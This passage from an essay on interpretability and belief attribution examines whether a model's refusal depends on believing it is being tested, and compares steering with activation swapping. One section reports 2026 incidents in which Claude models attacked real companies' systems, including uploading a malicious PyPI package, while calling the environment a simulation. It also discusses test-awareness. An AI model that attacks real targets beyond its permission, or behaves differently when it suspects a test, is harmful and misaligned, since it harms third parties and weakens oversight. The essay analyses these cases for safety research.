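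Steering four of the models towards "evaluation" nevertheless made them talk about tests more. Each model's largest increase was between about 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Heidari and colleagues measured what the models said about being tested, so their results do not show whether the models also behaved better.

If steering with a direction makes a model talk more about being tested, that does not prove that the direction means "this is a test". *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy increased its awareness of tests about as much as steering it with features related to scheming.

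### Steering and swapping

Steering changes the activations h to

h + λv

where v is the chosen vector and λ is the strength, which is negative when the researcher wants to suppress something. The same change applies to every input. An interchange intervention instead uses the value that a source input produces. Suppose the coordinate along v is 2 in tests and 0 in real use. Steering with a strength of −5 would change 2 to −3, a value that neither kind of input produces, while a swap would change it to 0.

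This matters because researchers often choose the strength by how much they can steer the model before its output degrades. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used roughly the strongest steering that did not produce noticeable amounts of garbled or strange output. That strength may not match the natural difference between a test and real use.

Swapping along a single direction does not solve the problem of mixed vectors. Suppose t records "this is a test", c records ethical caution, and the model refuses a harmful request whenever c is above 1.5, whatever the value of t. A test has t = 2 and c = 2, while a matching request that looks real has t = 0 and c = 2. The researcher's vector mixes t and c equally, so any movement along it changes both by the same amount.

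| Intervention on the test input | t | c | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | Refuses |
| Steer away from the mixed vector | 1 | 1 | Complies |
| Swap along the mixed vector | 1 | 1 | Complies |
| Copy both t and c from the matching input | 0 | 2 | Refuses |

The sum of t and c is 4 in the test and 2 in the matching request, so the swap lowers each by 1. The swap, like steering, wrongly suggests that the model refused because it recognised a test. Copying the whole state gives the right result because the two inputs differ only in whether they look like tests.

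Steering can still give a developer a rough idea of how a model might behave if it were less suspicious. But to find out why the model refused on a particular occasion, she needs to know whether the natural difference between a test and real use would have changed that refusal. She can test this by swapping in the state from a well-matched source, as long as the swapped state includes everything the difference affects at that point.

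### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

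In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and revised this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they were. It had since asked the models further questions and rerun the three original incidents from various points with edited transcripts.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

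The researchers then added stronger signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead with the attack about 45 percent of the time, as before. The attack therefore did not depend on the model being sure its target was simulated. However, an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. The model may have been willing to attack unless it was certain the target was real.

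The second model, an internal research model, eventually recognised a real company and stopped. It did so in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point, and never when the researchers made the company look fictitious. It stopped every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and 14 percent of the time when they began it with a neutral statement. What this model wrote about its situation could therefore affect what it did.

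Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. The researchers varied the evidence about these two points separately:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Reruns with actions against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
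| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

These results suggest that the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. The business record is a weak test of whether its belief about the company also mattered, because the model already thought the company was real. The notice and the note could also have worked as new instructions, whatever the model had believed about permission.

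All these edits changed the text that the models read or wrote. The only evidence from inside the network came from tools that interpret activations. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions showed signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. Another detected activations associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text.

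Anthropic considers these findings inconclusive on their own, partly because the first tool's output can include fabrications. The company reports no experiment that changed the activations to see whether the model would act differently. Even if Mythos 5 represented the internet as real, that representation may not have influenced the attack. Similarly, a probe could tell believed colours from real ones using information that did not control the answer.

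### What a full test would need

A full test would start with a high-level causal model that has separate variables for the possible reasons. Let T be 1 if the language model believes it is being tested, and H be 1 if it judges the requested action harmful. The base input is a harmful request that looks like a test, and the language model refuses. One source input contains the same request but looks real, so only T differs. The other looks like a test but contains a harmless request, so only H differs.

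| Hypothesis: the model refuses if | After copying T | After copying H | After copying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is harmful | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| The action is harmful and this is a test | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| The action is harmful or this is a test | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

In the last row, each reason is enough for the refusal, so the model still refuses when only one variable is copied. If one reason normally prevents the other from having an effect, the experimenter would also have to hold the second at its original value, as we did with Alice.

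The paired inputs would be hard to write. Replacing a fictitious company with a real one makes a situation look less like a test, but it also introduces a real victim, so H may change along with T. The experimenter would have to check that the model still represented the rest of the scenario as equally harmful.

The experimenter should also make the swap before the model writes a sentence such as "this looks like a test", or edit that sentence as well. Otherwise, the model can read it at every later step and restore the belief she removed.

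T may also need to be two variables. Believing that its behavior is being checked gives a model a reason to behave well, while believing that nothing around it is real can give it an excuse to cause harm. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, and in all of those runs its reasoning treated the environment, or the people and bots in it, as fake. Some of the Sonnet 4.5 vectors were about tests and others were about fiction or simulation, so subtracting them could have changed either belief.

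The edited transcripts from the incidents would be a good place to start. For Opus 4.7, a researcher could run one version with the notice refusing access and one without, then copy activations from the first into the second just before the model decides whether to attack. If the attack stopped, she could look for a smaller state that controlled the decision and check that it also responded to other evidence about permission.

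## Is there a fact about which belief was used?

Suppose a researcher finds a state in Claude Opus 4.7 that seems to mean "I have permission", and swapping it changes the decision to attack exactly as she predicted. This doesn't prove that the model attacked because it believed it had permission. Her map may have been too flexible, another description might fit the network just as well, and a state that controls a decision need not be a belief.

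### Accepting any pass

Geiger and colleagues come close to saying that passing the test is enough. An algorithm that abstracts a network correctly predicts what the network would do under many interventions, and on Woodward's account an explanation has to do that. If we only want to explain one precisely defined pattern of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to imagine what more we could demand. They know that many people would refuse to say that the one-step equality circuit judges each pair separately. Those people need some other reason to refuse, because the translated algorithm correctly predicts what the circuit would do under the interventions.

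This is a reasonable view of what carrying out an algorithm requires. But it does not settle which belief produced a particular output, because a counterfactual can be true of a route that was inactive at the time, such as the one through the dormant unit in the network with three hidden units.

Accepting every pass also means that rival accounts can be true together. This is sometimes harmless. Sun and Toneva remark that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, so any network with a simpler description has at least two correct descriptions. But with reversible maps, the formula "M and (L or R)" also fitted a network that researchers had trained to use "(L and M) or (M and R)", so someone who accepts every pass has to say that this network used both formulas.

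### What could justify a restriction?

A more cautious view is that a pass counts only if the map is linear, simple, or suited to the way the system works. The best reason to prefer linear maps is that a single unit in the next layer can read any one direction, because it responds to a weighted sum of activations. Reading a lookup table would take much more machinery. Neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb that if a linear formula can recover information from one part of the brain, other parts can probably use it.

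But later units may not read a direction even if they could, and Sutter and colleagues found parasite features using only linear maps. Allowing only linear maps can also exclude too much, as it would for the recurrent networks that repeated lists of symbols. According to Geiger and colleagues, neuroscientists disagree about this too, with some considering linear maps too permissive and others considering them needlessly strict.

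Simplicity has a different justification. People and neural networks both tend to favour compact solutions when they learn, so before anyone has run a test, a simple algorithm is more likely than a complicated one. A network may still have learned a clumsy algorithm, though. Simplicity also doesn't help us choose between the two formulas for "exclusive or", because they are equally simple.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give a more exact result for a layer whose coordinates are divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. A change of coordinates preserves a constructive abstraction built on those blocks if each variable still has its own block and setting that block still sets the variable. They prove that every such abstraction survives any reversible change within a block, including a non-linear one, and any later reordering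 of the coordinates, provided that one keeps track of which block each coordinate came from. Any other change destroys at least one abstraction.

Their example of a harmful change starts with two variables, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1 and each in its own block. The new variables are

Y₁ = 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ, and 0 if they are equal

Y₂ = X₂

Suppose an experimenter wants to set X₁ to 0 and has only the new variables to work with. She must set Y₁ to the value of X₂, so she has to look up X₂ first. She also needs both new variables to find out what X₁ is.

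The change of variables that made the one-step equality circuit look like the two-step one is almost identical, except that it recorded whether two values were equal instead of whether they differed. The theorem explains that this change is odd because it mixes variables, not because it is non-linear. Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone therefore means something different in each description. If an experimenter has to check the train belief before she knows how to alter the hotel belief, she has not found a separate hotel belief, at least among the variables she is working with.

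However, the theorem takes the blocks as given. Someone who started from Y₁ and Y₂ could make the same complaint about X₁ and X₂. Mixing can also be harmless when its effects on a high-level variable cancel out. To choose between the two sets of variables, we have to look at the connections and see which quantities the later parts of the network respond to. That seems to be the best way to understand what makes a map suit the system, and an experimenter can check whether a map meets this restriction.

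Zaghw and colleagues also trained several small networks independently on artificial data. They took edits that changed a high-level variable in one network, translated them block by block into another, and found that they had approximately the same effects there. This result is relevant to Networks A and B from 1990, which stored nearly the same sentences but seemed to have nothing in common in their units and weights. Two networks can differ in every coordinate and still share states that play the same role, though one small experiment cannot show how often this happens.

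### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Most tasks are open-ended, and for these Geiger and colleagues want a network to handle new cases as well as pass the test. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If she has learned to judge each pair and compare the results, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If she fails, the state we took to mean "these two are the same" meant at most "these two faces have the same expression". The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that we are justified in attributing representations to a network only when they play a central part in how it handles new cases.

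Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly on five tasks, including the ones about Mary and John and about prices. They then made changes that should not matter to the task, such as adding spelling mistakes or writing the names in another language. These changes lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98 to 71 percent.

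Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. In the name task, the relevant state records whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers copied this state from the new sentence into several familiar sentences that the model answered correctly. If the model then answered the familiar sentences with the names that the algorithm predicted, it was probably using its usual method on the new sentence too, so the researchers predicted that it would answer the new sentence correctly.

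They compared this with two simpler methods. One used the model's confidence in its answer, and the other used a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Task and change | Method | Familiar inputs | Changed inputs |
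|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with a different currency format | Confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| | Probe | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Names, in a different language | Confidence | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| | Probe | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On familiar price questions, the probe was the best of the three methods, but it did little better than guessing once the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation's performance fell much less, and over all the tasks it was the best method for 8 of the 10 kinds of change. It did less well where the researchers knew little about how the model reached its answers. For example, on familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it did no better than the model's own confidence.

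These results are good evidence that the states found by swapping are part of how the model works on a wide range of inputs. A state that was only an artifact of a flexible search would be unlikely to predict mistakes in another language. New inputs that differ only slightly from the old ones are a weaker check, since some of the false states described earlier also worked on new sentences.

A model can also use a state that is a poor predictor of whether its answer is right. Huang and colleagues found that states with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but not once the IIA was close to 1. Some states in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes these states correctly even when it goes wrong later. Clouseau could likewise recall the train timetable correctly, use it, and then reason badly. His belief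 about the train would help explain his conclusion but wouldn't indicate whether the conclusion was right.

When two states have a similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts better. This is sensible advice for finding out how a model usually works. But requiring a state to predict new behaviour would be too strict for our question, because someone can act on a reason once and never again.

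### What the evidence licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to show which claims each kind of evidence can support. If a state correlates with refusal, we can say that refusal is readable from that state. If changing the state changes how often the model refuses, we can claim that effect for the prompts tested. We can't say that we have found the mechanism of refusal, or that changing the state will work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A claim about a single prompt, such as "the model would have refused this request if that state had been different", needs even stronger evidence and doesn't by itself extend to other prompts.

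They consider claims about single prompts largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In one respect such claims are easy to check in a network, because an experimenter can run the same prompt again with one state changed, which nobody can do with Clouseau. But the second run only shows what happens when certain numbers are different. It can't show that changing them removed the belief about the hotel and nothing else.

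Usually, some hypotheses remain that the available tests cannot tell apart, as when the hotel always closes on the day the train stops. Joshi and colleagues add that what an interpreter can discover depends on how she can interact with the model. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

A difference can exist even if no one has the means to detect it. So when an experimenter cannot tell whether a network used the hotel belief or the train belief, she should first suspect that she needs another test. Some philosophers think that in certain cases no further test would help, because there is no fact about which belief was used.

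### Equally good descriptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is real enough because it is so useful in describing how an object moves, even though it is not a part that one could remove. Dennett invents the "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost, to show that not every well-defined abstraction counts as real in this way. A variable that exists only in a lookup table is much like the lost sock centre. It has a definite value on every run, but it is no use for anything else.

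Dennett also allows that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person and both predict her well, with no deeper fact that makes one of them right. His interpreters rely mostly on behaviour. An experimenter who can intervene inside a network has much more evidence, and can decide between many accounts that fit the behaviour equally well, including preemption and overdetermination. Some competing accounts might still fit the results of every intervention equally well.

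Philosophers of computation have found indeterminacy in very simple devices. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe a gate with two inputs and one output. Each input and the output can have a low voltage (0 to 3 volts), a medium one (4 to 6) or a high one (7 to 10). Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output. To treat the gate as a logic gate, we have to group the medium voltage with either the low or the high one.

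| Input voltages | Output voltage | If medium counts as "true" | If medium counts as "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | false, false → false |
| low, medium | medium | false, true → true | false, false → false |
| low, high | high | false, true → true | false, true → true |
| medium, medium | medium | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| medium, high | high | true, true → true | false, true → true |
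| high, high | medium | true, true → true | true, true → false |

The gate computes "or" under the first grouping and "exclusive or" under the second. Both groupings are simple and correctly predict every intervention on the inputs.

The grouping even affects whether an output is overdetermined. Suppose both inputs are high, so the output is medium, and someone turns one input down to low. The output rises to high. If medium counts as "true", the output was true and stays true, so each input was enough for it. If medium counts as "false", the output changes from false to true, so it depended on both inputs. The voltages are the same under either grouping, but the two descriptions concern different effects. One is whether the output was above 3 volts, and the other is whether it was above 6. We have to specify which effect we mean before we can say whether the inputs overdetermined it, and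 then there is only one answer.

Another kind of indeterminacy comes from what the states stand for. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. It computes "and" if a high voltage means "true", but "or" if a high voltage means "false". They think there may be no fact about which it computes. A gate for "not" doesn't have this problem, since it still computes "not" when we exchange the labels. What an ordinary slide rule computes also depends on what its lengths stand for. It adds lengths, but it multiplies numbers because its makers marked the lengths on a logarithmic scale.

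Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, breaks such ties. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report several answers:

- Oron Shagrir thinks the gate carries out all of these functions but typically computes only one, which depends on what its states represent.
- Gualtiero Piccinini thinks it depends on how the device interacts with its surroundings.
- Egan, who defended everyday psychology against the 1990 argument, thinks it depends on what the scientist is trying to explain.
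- Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation, and is not alarmed by it.

Fresco and colleagues argue that a neuroscientist who thinks a group of neurons computes "and" should also examine the neighbouring structures, which may rule out "or". They think stopping at "it computes one or the other" would be a mistake, because there is often more to discover.

A trained network leaves less room for these ties than a single gate does. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out that the builders of a computer know in advance how to read its states, while a natural system has no such plan and may perform infinitely many computations, depending on how one decodes it. A language model is in between, because its users settle what its input and output words mean, but nobody has settled what its middle states mean. However, every middle state feeds into later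 layers, which can play the part that neighbouring neurons play in Fresco and colleagues' account. If everything that reads the gate's output treats medium like low, "exclusive or" is the better description of what the gate contributes.

In the later layers, one part of a network might respond to anything above 3 volts and another only to more than 6. The gate would then act as "or" for the first part and "exclusive or" for the second. An experimenter who asked which of the two the network used would wrongly assume that it could have used only one.

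### Does the state have to be a belief?

Even if an experimenter rules out every false route and only one description is left, an eliminativist can still say that the experimenter has discovered a new kind of state and given it an old name. On that view, the discovery no more shows that beliefs exist than finding out what heat is showed that caloric exists.

Chalmers discusses this reply in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be crude terms that researchers will have to refine or replace. But he thinks it is hard to explain what people or AI systems do without something like goals and models of the world. He therefore proposes generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat has them because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also rejects a premise of the argument about Network A,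 that a system can have attitudes only if its architecture is built around them.

His long-term aim is a "thought log", a record of the attitudes that an AI system has from moment to moment. It could be extended into a log of reasons, which would link one attitude to another whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. Clouseau's log would link the belief about the train, the belief about the hotel, or both to "the butler is lying". The dispute is over whether anything in a network could make such a link correct.

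For such a log, knowing which proposition a system represents isn't enough. Believing there has been an earthquake is very different from wanting or supposing one, though all three represent the same event. A swap might show that a state meaning "the hotel is closed" controls the verdict on the butler, but the model could be in that state because it believes the hotel is closed or because someone asked it to imagine that it is. As with the state that held the colour of Anna's cup, the experimenter also has to find what determines how the model treats the content.

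Chalmers observes that researchers who locate facts by restoring activations, and then edit them, rely almost entirely on what Harding calls use rather than information. After one such edit, a model generated text that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the researchers had not found a robust representation of the fact.

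A state should count as the belief that the hotel is closed only if the network itself carries the information about the hotel to the verdict. It is not enough for the state to contain that information and be used, because a parasite feature appears to meet both conditions even though only the map connects the information to the use.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, study models' beliefs through their answers alone. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked 16 questions about every case. In one area, the model read part of a game in which one player is secretly a werewolf. It then had to estimate the probability that a certain player was the werewolf, decide whether to vote against that player, and accept or refuse bets at various odds. From some of the answers, the researchers inferred a single number between 0 and 1 to represent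 the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. With the best models, asking for a probability alone gave more than 90 percent of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers. Weaker models were much less consistent and often set a higher standard for a decision when the question presented it as a bet.

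This is good evidence that it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs. But the number represents a conclusion, such as "this player is probably the werewolf", not the reasons for it. A model that relied on the player's silence and one that relied on the player's voting record could arrive at the same number and give the same 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether a belief needs any particular kind of internal state. An experimenter could search for a state that tracks the inferred number and then swap it between cases. A change in all 16 answers together would be much better evidence of a belief than a change in one.

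They also had two models reason about a case before answering. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to write. Some beliefs therefore seem to belong to a single run rather than to the weights, which is another reason to ask about one output at a time.

An eliminativist can accept all of this and still refuse to use the word "belief". Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which is the real one are at least partly verbal. What remains of the 1990 argument seems to be a dispute of this kind once a network has separate states that carry information to an output.

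### Relative facts, and people

Once we have chosen the variables and the map, the result of a swap is a matter of fact, but it is relative to those choices, just as a passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track. We may still want to know whether there is a fact about which belief was used that does not depend on those choices.

The question often fixes the variables. Someone who asks whether Clouseau relied on the hotel or the train has already said which two states interest her. Choosing the map is harder, because she still has to say which part of the system stands for each state. If every acceptable map gave the same verdict, we could reasonably speak of a fact without adding "relative to this map". The theorem about untrained networks shows that the maps will not all agree if every reversible map is acceptable. They can agree if we accept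 only maps that are consistent with what the later parts of the network respond to. Zaghw and colleagues' result helps here because it guarantees that maps differing only inside the blocks give the same verdict.

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted networks with people, for whom we ordinarily assume there is a definite fact about which belief was used. It is not obvious that this fact is any more absolute for people than for networks. The variables in Alice's story, "she wants to talk" and "she wants to send e-mail", come from everyday psychology, so we hardly notice that anyone chose them. Nobody has found the corresponding states in a brain and swapped them.

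As Chalmers recounts, David Lewis described the general problem in 1974. He asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants if we knew everything about him as a physical system and nothing about his mind. If only one answer were consistent with the physical facts, Karl's beliefs would not depend on anyone's choice of description. No existing theory provides such an answer. According to Chalmers, theories based on how a system uses its states often allow several answers.

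Our confidence that there is a fact about Alice rests mainly on how well everyday explanations work and on what she would tell us. Those are good reasons to think that her two desires are separate states of some kind, but they don't show that there is only one correct way to divide up her mind. Suppose she wanted to talk to her assistant about a grant application and to send an e-mail about the same application. We could describe her as having two desires, or as having a single desire to get the application finished. There might then be no answer to whether the desire to talk or the desire to send the e-mail moved her, even for someone who knew everything about her brain.

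Clouseau's beliefs are easier to separate. He could learn that the hotel was open without changing his mind about the train, and any sensible description of him must allow for that. If, on every such description, only the train belief led him to his conclusion, then the question of which belief he used has an answer that is determinate enough for everyday psychology. The same could be true of a network.
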